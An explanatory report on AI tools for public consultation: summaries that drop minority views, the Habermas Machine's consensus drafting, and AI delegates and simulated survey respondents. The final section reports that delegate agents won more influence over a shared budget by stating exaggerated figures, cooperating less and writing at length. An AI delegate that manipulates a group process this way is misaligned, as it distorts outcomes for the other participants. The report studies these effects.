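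Rating summaries this way is expensive, so the researchers tested whether language models could do it instead. The models rated the same summaries from the same people's points of view, but the correlation between their ratings and the human ones never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Even an excellent judge would have scored well below 1, because only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, and individual ratings are noisy. Still, a convener who asks one chatbot to evaluate another's summary learns little about what residents would think of it.

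The researchers therefore trained a small model on 3,600 of the human judgements. Its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgements, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. They used it to score summaries by 18 models, whose overall average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

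The researchers examined how minorities fared under two definitions. The first covered people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. The second covered people whose opinions were unlike the rest in meaning, as identified by software. The gap in the table is the average representation score of everyone else minus that of the minority.

| Minority | Question | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Felt different from most people | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 |
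| Felt different from most people | How AI has changed your life | About 0.02 |
| Unusual in meaning | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Unusual in meaning | How AI has changed your life | 0.04 |
| Unusual in meaning | All ten questions | 0.036 |
| Chosen at random, as a control | All ten questions | 0.001 |

These gaps look small partly because the researchers rescaled an eight-point range to run from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the original five-point rating, and 0.036 is about 0.3. The gap on tariffs is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. Switching models would have made little difference, since every model's gap across the ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040.

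These scores came from the trained model, not from the people whose opinions were at stake, and the model may be less accurate for unusual opinions. Some of the gap is harmless. One of the unusual opinions came from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 answers can reasonably leave that out. The two definitions picked out groups that overlapped by less than 10 per cent. Neither was designed to find a group that shares a specific complaint, such as the wheelchair users, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how such a group would fare.

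The paper tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, and people near the top of the list were represented no better or worse than people near the bottom. Its introduction nevertheless lists bias from the order of the opinions among its findings.

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. A later study, *DOCKET* (2026), had models write comments on proposed US regulations in the role of different interest groups. Procedural points made up 60 per cent of the models' claims but only 16 per cent of people's, and claims from personal experience were rarer than in people's comments, at 0.8 per cent. Writing comments is a different task from summarising them, but a summariser with the same tendency would report that residents wanted a longer consultation period and leave out the taxi and the pharmacy.

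### How 200 people can vanish

Suppose 5,000 residents answer the council's question, and 200 of them (4 per cent) say that closing Market Street would cut disabled people off from the pharmacy. The council wants a ten-point summary. Software divides the answers at random into 50 batches of 100, and a model lists the main topics in each batch.

If 200 of 5,000 answers mention the pharmacy and a model summarises them in 50 batches, an average batch contains four of those mentions. If a topic needs eight mentions to get onto a batch's list, the pharmacy will appear by chance on about 5 per cent of the lists, or two or three of the 50. Other topics will appear on all 50, so when the model merges the lists, it either drops the pharmacy or puts it under "parking and access". Every sentence in the finished summary may still be accurate and have a citation. A model that could read all 5,000 answers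 at once might also leave the pharmacy out, because ten other topics have more mentions.

A full table of labelled counts makes the omission visible. These are four of its rows:

| Topic | Answers | Share | In the ten-point summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later buses | 1,450 | 29% | Yes |
| Litter (tenth most common) | 350 | 7% | Yes |
| Disabled access to the pharmacy | 200 | 4% | No |
| None of the listed topics | 90 | 1.8% | No |

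The council can decide in advance that any topic with at least 50 answers gets its own line, however short. It may also want a rule for serious problems that only three people mention. CAT searches separately for rare but relevant points, called "golden insights", which officials review along with the main topics.

The count works only if somebody has put the pharmacy on the list of topics. Otherwise the 200 answers are counted under a broader topic or in the last row. In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of answers as containing a point that none of the listed topics covered. The Incubator took this as reassurance that no common topic was missing, but a view held by 4 per cent of respondents would fit within that 4.5 per cent. The Incubator also tested whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of topics, but it left out any topic with less than 5 per cent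 of the answers, so both checks could have missed the pharmacy.

Labelling errors distort small counts more than large ones. Suppose the model recognises 85 per cent of the answers about the pharmacy and wrongly adds the label to 3 per cent of the others. It will find 170 of the 200 and add 144 that don't belong, for a total of 314. If the convener knows both error rates from a human check, it can correct the share:

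true share = (labelled share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (6.28 − 3) / (85 − 3), or 4 per cent. The same errors would change the count for buses from 1,450 answers to about 1,339, a much smaller relative change.

The Department for Transport discourages officials from quoting exact percentages, because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the percentages don't describe the public. It prefers wording such as "a dominant view was". This advice is sensible for the buses, but it gives officials no way to mention the pharmacy. The council needs the count to make sure it notices the 200 people, even though it can't use the count to work out how many residents agree with them.

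### Checking a summary before anyone relies on it

The first check is for two people to read a random sample of answers and write their own list of topics before they see the software's. If a share *p* of respondents hold a view, the chance that a sample of *n* answers contains no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one example, the readers need 74 answers for a view held by 4 per cent and 299 for a view held by 1 per cent. Officials who reviewed CAT's topics took one to five hours per 100 answers, so even the larger sample is feasible for a council. A cautious team would read more, because one example may not be enough to recognise a topic.

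The same readers can then measure the error rates by checking 100 answers that carry the pharmacy label and several hundred that don't, again without being shown which is which. For a rare topic, this is more efficient than a purely random sample, because 300 random answers would include only about 12 on the pharmacy. If one in 100 of the unlabelled answers is about the pharmacy, the software has missed nearly 50 people.

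The model's own confidence scores can't replace this work. The Department for Transport hoped to use the probabilities behind CAT's labels to flag doubtful ones, but the model gave a probability near 100% to every label the team tested, including the wrong ones. CAT's published confidence intervals measure only how much the counts would vary with a different sample of answers, not labelling errors.

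Error rates also need checking group by group, since a model may misread people who write in dialect or in a second language. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. These similar scores are encouraging, but the margins of error suggest that disabled people wrote most of the answers, so the result doesn't show how well the tool handles a heavily outnumbered group. The Department for Transport also found no consistent differences by age, ethnicity, education or language, but its respondents came from Prolific, and only 11 were aged 70 or over and only seven had no formal qualifications. Neither comparison is much evidence of how a model would perform in a council consultation where pensioners send in handwritten letters.

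The convener can also shuffle the answers and run the analysis several times. DeliberationBank found no order effect, but it tested only two models, and shuffling takes little effort. It also changes which answers share a batch, which gives a rare topic another chance to be noticed. Suppose one run has a 40 per cent chance of listing the pharmacy. Five independent runs would list it at least once 92 per cent of the time, but a majority of the five would list it only 32 per cent of the time. The convener should therefore keep every topic that comes up in any run and let people prune the list. Runs of the same model tend to miss the same topics, so the real gain will be smaller.

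For labels, a majority vote removes random mistakes. CAT pools topics from several shuffled readings, then labels an answer only if most of its models agree. Jigsaw reports that when Sensemaker is rerun, statements land in the same topics about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, a topic with 200 answers could shrink by 20 on a rerun, or grow by more than 20 if answers move in from larger topics.

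Finally, the convener can ask participants whether the summary includes their main point. According to Jigsaw, more than 90 per cent of participants in We the People felt that the summary represented their opinions. A high average can hide a group whose point was left out. If all 200 residents who wrote about the pharmacy felt left out and everyone else was satisfied, the council would report 96 per cent satisfaction, but a breakdown by topic would show 0 per cent for the pharmacy. Participants should also see the labels on their own answers, because the wheelchair user will notice if the software has filed the taxi under "parking".

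### Who decides what the council knows

In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that no summary of public input is neutral. The person or machine that condenses the input also determines which views the institution will see. A councillor who reads a ten-point summary can't consider a point it left out, and may sincerely say that nobody raised it.

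This conflicts with how governments describe their tools. DSIT states that Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. That is true in a narrow sense, since officials decide what to do about benefits or taxis. But the software proposes the topics, and if the officials reviewing them don't notice that one is missing, its absence will affect everything they do next. DSIT does acknowledge unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI and still make sure that every response is properly read and considered.

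Noveck wants AI-assisted listening to be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, be traceable and contestable, and connect clearly to decisions. Traceability usually means that a reader can click on a sentence in the summary and see the answers behind it. This helps readers spot invented claims but not omissions, since missing sentences have no links. To find omissions such as the pharmacy, readers also need links from every answer to its labels, and from every label to its place in the summary or to a note that the summary leaves it out.

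Contestability means that the people a summary represents can challenge it. For the council, this could simply mean publishing a draft with the full table of topics, allowing two weeks for objections, and having a person answer each one. Most residents won't object, and those who do will be the more confident ones, so objections can't replace a random check. The objection period also gives campaigns a second chance to lobby. A campaign could demand ten more mentions of its cause, although the table would show how many people had originally raised it.

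The anthropologist Janet Connor makes a deeper criticism in *Computing Consensus*. She argues that opinions form in conversation between people in particular situations, and that language models abstract them further from the people who hold them and the conflicts behind them, producing generic text that looks like agreement. A Dutch civic association she contacted gave up Polis after one trial because it saw no substantive connection between the statements the software had identified as consensus. Better links and counts wouldn't answer this criticism, since they help readers find the original answers but don't get the people who wrote them to talk to each other.

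Her argument is most persuasive when a summary is presented as what the public agrees on. It is weaker against a tool that sorts 5,000 answers so that officials can find the 200 about the pharmacy and read them in full. Human summaries also strip opinions of their context, and a team that has time to read only a sample will miss some opinions. For a council with two policy officers, the realistic alternative to software may be that nobody reads the answers.

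## Drafting a statement that a divided group can endorse

A joint statement needs the approval of the people it represents, so software that drafts one may leave out a point that many people made or add a compromise that nobody suggested. A summary of 5,000 answers only has to report what people wrote, and it can do that well even if nobody likes the result. Suppose 200 residents say that closing Market Street would cut them off from the pharmacy. A summary should include their objection, while a draft statement might propose closing the street but letting taxis through, because more people would sign that.

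The most prominent system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK. The machine acts as a caucus mediator: it collects each participant's views privately, then proposes a text to the whole group.

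### One round with three people and three drafts

Each participant gets five minutes to write an opinion. A language model turns the group's opinions into 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates. The Schulze method then combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots.

Suppose the question is whether to close Market Street to cars, and the first model writes only three drafts. Ana wants the street closed because of the fumes. Dev has a shop there and worries about trade. Elif drives her mother to the pharmacy. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 10, for how much the second model predicts each person will agree with each draft.

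| Draft | Ana | Dev | Elif |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Close the street to cars every day | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B: Close it on Saturdays only | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C: Keep it open and plant trees | 1 | 5 | 8 |

Software converts these scores into rankings. Dev and Elif rank B above A, and Ana and Dev rank B above C, so B wins each contest by two votes to one.

B would also win if the software added up the scores, with 16 points against 14 for C. But suppose Elif writes so angrily that the model gives her 1 for B and 10 for C. The totals become 13 and 16, and C wins, although Elif's order of preference hasn't changed. That kind of exaggeration doesn't affect rankings, but Elif could still change the result by writing as if she preferred a daily closure to a Saturday one. Each draft would then beat one rival and lose to the other, and B's win would become a three-way tie.

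The machine repeats this simulated election to produce several winning drafts, which the participants then rate and rank themselves. Everyone then criticises the group's favourite, again in private. If that is B, Ana might write that one day a week is too little, and Elif that Saturday is when her mother collects her medicine. The first model receives these criticisms along with the original opinions and the winning draft. One of its new drafts might propose a six-month trial of Saturday closures, with taxis and disabled drivers exempt and a review before any extension. The new drafts go through the same simulated and real votes, and participants finally choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

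The machine's real statements are longer, at about 126 words, and usually read more like a shared opinion than a plan.

The first model learned from earlier groups' opinions and the statements they rated highly, and the second learned from participants' rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the simulated election contributed most to winning approval. A convener who asks a chatbot for one consensus statement skips that election.

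The voting rule also matters. If Dev had shared Ana's ranking, the daily closure would have won outright, no matter how much Elif hated it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines which rule the machine should use, given that a language model can write practically endless alternatives.

### Machine drafts against human drafts

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, neither revised after criticism, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

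That is a modest lead, since 50 per cent would have meant a draw. The machine's statements were also about 21 words longer on average, and participants preferred longer statements. They still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers corrected for length. A panel of 155 people who hadn't taken part in the discussions judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

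The machine's speed may matter more than the 56 per cent. With only five opinions to read, the machine took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

Criticism improved the drafts. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked a text more just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but only some of the new statements took them into account, and participants ranked those higher.

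### How far people moved

Before and after the discussions, participants rated their agreement with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers defined group agreement as the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. In the three main sets of groups, the average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. When one person in a group of five switches to the majority, that group's score rises by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one person switching in one of every five groups.

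Participants reported no change in their view in 60 per cent of rounds, and in 30 per cent they said they had moved closer to the group's opinion.

To check whether reading other people's views could produce this shift without a mediator, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement didn't change. These groups also skipped the criticism step, which could itself explain the difference. But an exploratory analysis found a similar shift in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, and those groups hadn't written criticisms either. The shift may therefore come from a good joint statement, whether a person or a machine writes it.

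On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority position. To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used software that compares meanings to place every opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no". Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly their share of the group, and 0.36 in the statements revised after criticism. This suggests that minorities use the criticism step to pull the text towards their view, and that the machine revises it accordingly. But the measure only captures which way a statement leans, so a text could move towards "no" on closing Market Street without mentioning the pharmacy.

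People's own views shifted somewhat towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, depending on the set of groups.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, who met for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could look for shifts in the same direction across groups. They found some evidence of such shifts on five of the questions.

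| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence for the last three was marginal, and views on Brexit didn't change. Four of the five shifts were towards positions British voters would call left-wing, so the model may have nudged people. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards "yes" when their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This test could still miss a bias that affected all groups equally. All the groups used the machine, so it's unknown what the same people would have concluded without it. The sessions also lacked the expert witnesses that are standard in real citizens' assemblies.

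These results describe a system built on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. In 2024 it still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that had only been given instructions for the task. Models have become much better since then, so neither the 56 per cent nor that comparison shows what a system built today could do. How people react to a joint statement is less likely to have changed.

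### From five people to a thousand

The largest groups in these experiments had five members. The machine's designers discuss larger groups in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, but they present no new experiment. A model can now read a thousand opinions at once, but a person cannot easily check whether the resulting statement reflects them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also warn that seeking approval from a large group might produce short, bland statements, although the statements for small groups were informative.

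Their preferred solution is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

Layers make the process easier to check, but they can lose a small group's point, as summarising in batches can. If 40 of the 1,000 residents depend on driving to the pharmacy, only about a third of the tables would include any of them. At the final stage, people who had never heard the point would be judging statements that left it out. The published table statements would at least show where it disappeared.

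### Agreement on words and disagreement about action

Two people can sign the same sentence and expect different things from it. Dong and colleagues give the example of Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by about a percentage point. The question left real doubt about what a "yes" would have required. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge, before the vote, whether such a question is clear enough.

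The Habermas Machine experiments can't rule out the possibility that people endorsed a shared statement while still disagreeing about what to do. Participants rated statements about prisons and taxes without having to pay for anything or live with the result. The measure of group agreement can't detect this kind of disagreement either, because people can agree that "Taxes are too high" without agreeing on which tax to cut.

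The designers reply that common ground is a starting point. *Finding common ground* (Morrissey and Boswell, 2023), which they rely on, defines common ground as the information that the parties to a discussion agree to share. On this view, people can accept a statement for the purposes of the conversation without believing all of it, and the statement can even list what the group agrees and disagrees on. Someone may also endorse a statement because the process was fair. This is a reasonable defence of the machine as a tool for preparing negotiations. But it also means a high approval rate can't show that people agree on what to do, so a convener shouldn't present it to a council as proof that they do.

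The outside panel judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which is evidence against the worry that the machine wins approval by being vague. The AI-drafted statements in the ambiguity study described earlier also came from this machine, and vagueness didn't help them win approval. But all of those statements had already been through a process that selects for approval, so comparing them with one another can't show whether they are vaguer as a group than what people would have written. Michiel Bakker, who helped build the machine, also co-authored the ambiguity study.

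A statement can also sound decisive but be ambiguous. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, half of them designed so that simulated readers would disagree about how to apply them. When they asked a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was, its ranking was nearly the reverse of the correct one. So a convener can't find out whether a draft is clear just by asking a chatbot.

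### People who never meet

Participants in these experiments never speak to each other. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025), the most detailed critique of the machine, argues that this alone disqualifies the process as deliberation. People write twice and evaluate twice, all by themselves. They can't challenge someone's argument or defend their own, so any change of mind must come from a text that an algorithm predicted they would accept.

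The experiment with unmediated opinions makes this objection harder to dismiss. Group agreement rose when people read a machine's synthesis of others' opinions, but stayed the same when they read the opinions themselves. The synthesis may have shown people how their concerns fitted together, as a good human mediator does, or its polish may have persuaded them, and the results fit both explanations.

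Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy may fail in practice if the people who agreed to it don't trust each other. But they add that people who write in private don't have to perform for the group, and may be more willing to say what they think. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

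Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested one way of doing this in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, giving one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The person could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak, though neither changed their position on the policy. For neighbours who must keep living together after the decision about Market Street, that result may matter more than a jointly approved paragraph. *Habermolt* (2026) instead replaces the human participants with AI delegates.

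### The idea of deliberation inside the machine

Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. Its designers say Habermas proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. In Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asks people to be open to agreement while they argue, but treats actual consensus as unattainable. Deliberation can then succeed even if it reveals that two positions are irreconcilable. The machine can't produce that outcome because it always returns a winning statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument by another critic, Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion.

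Some of the critique is weaker. Palomo Hernández calls the machine's approach to fairness utilitarian because it picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but that describes a 2022 predecessor. The 2024 version combines rankings, so each person's ranking counts equally, however strongly they feel. Palomo Hernández also objects that an AI wrote the discussion questions and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. That is true of the experiments, but a town could use the machine on a question its residents had chosen, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges.

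The point about agreement still holds after these corrections. Tessler, Evans and colleagues answer that the output is a proposal that people can criticise or reject, and that a statement may record disagreement. But the models learned from ratings of how much people liked a statement, so one that honestly reported an impasse would succeed only if people liked it. Palomo Hernández had only the designers' publications to work from, and noted in 2025 that nobody outside the design team had used the machine. The designers also leave open how it behaves when a real decision depends on the text and participants have a reason to mislead it.

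### Training people to find the wording themselves

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) leaves the drafting to people and uses AI to predict how others would react. An AI interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones. A user writes a policy, and a language model predicts each interviewee's support for it on a scale from 0 to 100. The user can click on an interviewee, hear 60 to 90 seconds of that person explaining their views, and revise the policy.

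The researchers tested Agora on 44 university students. Some used the full version, while others saw only how predicted support was distributed. All tried to maximise support, and the most popular proposals earned a $50 bonus.

| | Heard the interviewees | Saw only the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted support at the end | 70–75% | 70–75% |
| Acknowledged other perspectives (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
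| Specificity (0 to 3) | 1.68 | 1.57 |
| Overall quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Felt they understood others (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.72 |

Only the differences in acknowledging other perspectives and in understanding others were statistically significant. The two groups reached the same level of support in different ways. Students who heard the interviews said they adjusted their policies to particular people's concerns, such as by adding support for small businesses. One student who saw only numbers described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself".

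The student directly describes using vagueness to win approval, and had much the same goal as the Habermas Machine, which also searches for wording with high predicted support. But this doesn't show that the vague wording would have won over real people, because the approval came from a model and the interviewees never saw the students' versions. Ravi and colleagues had checked the model only against the interviewees' views on the two original policies, where it was right 82 per cent of the time. The sample was also small, and most of the students were undergraduates.

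Agora suggests an easy precaution for conveners, which is to have whoever edits the joint statement, whether a person or a model, work from the reasons people gave as well as their scores. Agora could also help a committee learn to write better proposals before it meets. This use is closer to what its designers intend, since they present it as preparation for face-to-face discussion, but they haven't yet tested whether it improves that discussion.

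### When to draft, and how to spot a hollow consensus

Drafting suits a group that needs one text, such as neighbours writing to a developer, a party agreeing its platform or two sides preparing a negotiation. Participants should be able to reject the result, and somebody should work out the details in a later step. Drafting is a poor way to find out how a town is divided, because it is designed to smooth over divisions. It is also the wrong tool for sharing out a budget or for deciding whether a small group gets something it has a right to regardless of other people's approval, such as wheelchair access to a public building.

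The best test of a finished statement is to add something concrete and see who stops supporting it. Suppose the system produces "Market Street should work better for people on foot". The council shows each resident in a new random sample one of three versions. Asking the same person about all three wouldn't work as well, because people try to be consistent. The approval rates below are invented.

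| Version | People who want the street closed | People who want it open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 92% | 84% |
| With a cost of £60,000 a year | 78% | 70% |
| With the street closed on Saturdays | 90% | 31% |

The cost lowers approval by 14 points on both sides. People would rather not pay, but the two camps still agree. The Saturday closure brings back the original dispute, so the camps had not really agreed on the plan. An overall approval rate could hide this. If the camps were the same size, 60 per cent would still approve of the closure, and the council might announce that most residents supported the plan.

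A second test is to ask real residents from both camps which measures the statement would allow, and so gauge its ambiguity as Dong and colleagues do. They paid each participant $6 to judge 20 cases against two university speech policies. To have 30 residents each judge two rival drafts in the same way would cost $180 in payments.

Some warning signs are visible without an extra survey. One is that many people "slightly agree" but few strongly agree. Another is a sentence whose opposite nobody would defend, such as one saying that Market Street should work better for people on foot. A third is much lower approval among residents who took no part in the drafting, which suggests that participants were endorsing the process more than the text.

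The convener can also add "publish no joint statement" to the options that participants rank. The process could then end in disagreement, which Palomo Hernández says the machine does not allow. If that option wins, the council should publish the rival positions and how many people support each.

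## Letting AI agents speak for people who are absent

One round with the Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes, so a resident who joined one discussion a week would spend 13 hours a year, which few people will do. *Habermolt*, which describes a public platform for AI delegates, argues that existing systems have reduced the mediator's work but still require participants to read, write and come back. A delegate could attend in the resident's place.

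Researchers use names such as "digital twin" for three different things.

| | What the software starts from | Whom it stands for | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted vote | A person's age, politics or earlier votes | That person, who may not know about it | Usually nobody |
| AI delegate | An interview with the person | That person, with their consent | The person |
| Simulated respondent | A census profile or a description of a population | Nobody in particular | Nobody, though a real poll can expose its errors |

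For Market Street, a council could guess Chloe's missing vote on late buses from her other votes, have an agent interview her and argue for her, or simulate 1,000 residents who match the town's census. Only the interview lets Chloe say what she thinks about late buses.

### Predicting a vote

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) describes an experiment using data from a website where 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers retrained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and on details such as their age, education and politics. The models then predicted the other volunteers' choices from the same kinds of details.

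The best model was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A harder benchmark is to assume that everyone on the left picks Lula's policies and everyone on the right picks Bolsonaro's. The models beat this party-line rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the party-line rule can't be used.

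All six models made more errors for conservatives and centrists than for people on the left, and more for people without a college education. Some models also changed their answer in more than 30 per cent of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

Predictions of the whole group's preferences were more useful. The votes of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, or about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267. Adding predicted votes raised this to about 75 per cent. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, predicted votes added only 7 to 10 percentage points. In the Aarau experiment, AI stand-ins were also poor at reproducing individual ballots but better at reproducing the totals. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a theoretical study in which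 artificial delegates for absent voters produced budgets similar to those under full turnout.

These models are old, and newer ones probably predict better. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a recent study in which digital twins still didn't replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. Gudiño and colleagues themselves concluded that language models weren't ready for real use in this role.

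### Respondents who stand for nobody

In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) created 1,000 virtual residents for each of two American counties, matched them to census data and asked them about a hypothetical data centre. The exercise, including a comparison of three models, cost $36.

| | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated residents of Taylor County, Texas | 44% | 2% |
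| Simulated residents of Loudoun County, Virginia | 10% | 15% |
| Real voters in a national poll | 44% | 42% |

The simulated residents could choose "neutral", as 54 per cent did in Taylor County, but the national poll had no such option, so Wu and colleagues say the percentages aren't directly comparable. They point instead to agreement on topics, since both real and simulated respondents raised water use, electricity and tax revenue. A model could have produced these topics from a few news stories about data centres, without any information about Taylor County. Nobody polled the real residents of either county on the proposal, so the accuracy of the local results is unknown. The results also varied widely by model. In Taylor County, 91 per cent of the agents based on Alibaba's Qwen predicted positive economic effects, compared with 20 per cent of those based on GPT-5.

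*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to judge such numbers. It defines a model as worth *r* respondents if the model's average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, they were worth between 7 and 49. If a yes-or-no question splits the public evenly, a poll of 23 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

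The best model beat that average on three questions out of four. But a tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error, and a convener can't tell in advance which questions those will be. Asking several models doesn't help much, because they make the same mistakes. All sixteen together were worth 25 respondents. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

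*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) found that AI respondents came within about two points of real polls on approval of President Trump and on voting for Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Its publisher, Verasight, is a survey firm with an interest in human respondents. Pew Research Center also found that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults, and in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups. This is a particular problem when mapping opinion groups, because the map would show a town as more divided than it is.

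Simulations are more accurate when the model is given real answers. When Bang and colleagues gave the strongest model the whole population's results on a question, its estimates for a subgroup were as accurate as a survey of 163 real members of that subgroup, up from 27 without those results. A council could reasonably use simulated residents to refine a real poll, or to test the wording of seed statements before launch.

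Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. Election forecasters don't need to talk to voters, because the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. A council that simulates its residents to learn what they want from Market Street has no such check, so it would have to ask them anyway.

### Five agents share out a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of delegates so far. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, call their delegates "pluralistic agents". Each agent first interviews the person it will represent. The agents then hold a text discussion under aliases, each sending one message per round. Another agent, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it as the arguments come in.

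The researchers developed the system with simulated people, or personas, before trying it with real ones. In the first experiment, agents wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Their agreement would be a poor guide to whether the people they represent agree. It also gave the researchers little to study, so they switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority means less for another.

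Each agent had to help divide 100 per cent of a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The researchers measured influence by comparing the persona's preferred budget with the group's final one:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences)

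Suppose a persona wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20. The differences are 10, 0, 0 and 10, which add up to 20. Half of that is 10, so the similarity is 90. Each point below 100 means the group allocated 1 per cent of the money differently from how the persona would have.

In 5,947 discussions, the researchers randomly varied the instructions each persona gave its agent, the speaking order and the model behind each agent. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, gave figures or spoke later. Telling an agent to rely on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference to its influence. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less.

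A second experiment of 6,000 discussions used only Google's Gemini models and measured the sizes of the effects. The first two rows below show the reported effect multiplied by the full range of the instruction.

| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Cooperativeness set at 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| Stating the persona's preferred figures | 2.5 |
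| Stating exaggerated figures | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

These gains are substantial compared with the benefit of having an agent in the discussion at all. The final budget had an average similarity of 75.0 to the budget of a persona who took part and 68.8 to that of a persona who didn't, a difference of 6.2 points. If the effects can be added together, an agent that is wordy, stubborn and precise gains 9 points over one that is brief, agreeable and vague, so an agent's instructions can matter more than whether it takes part. In a budget of £1 million, 9 points is £90,000.

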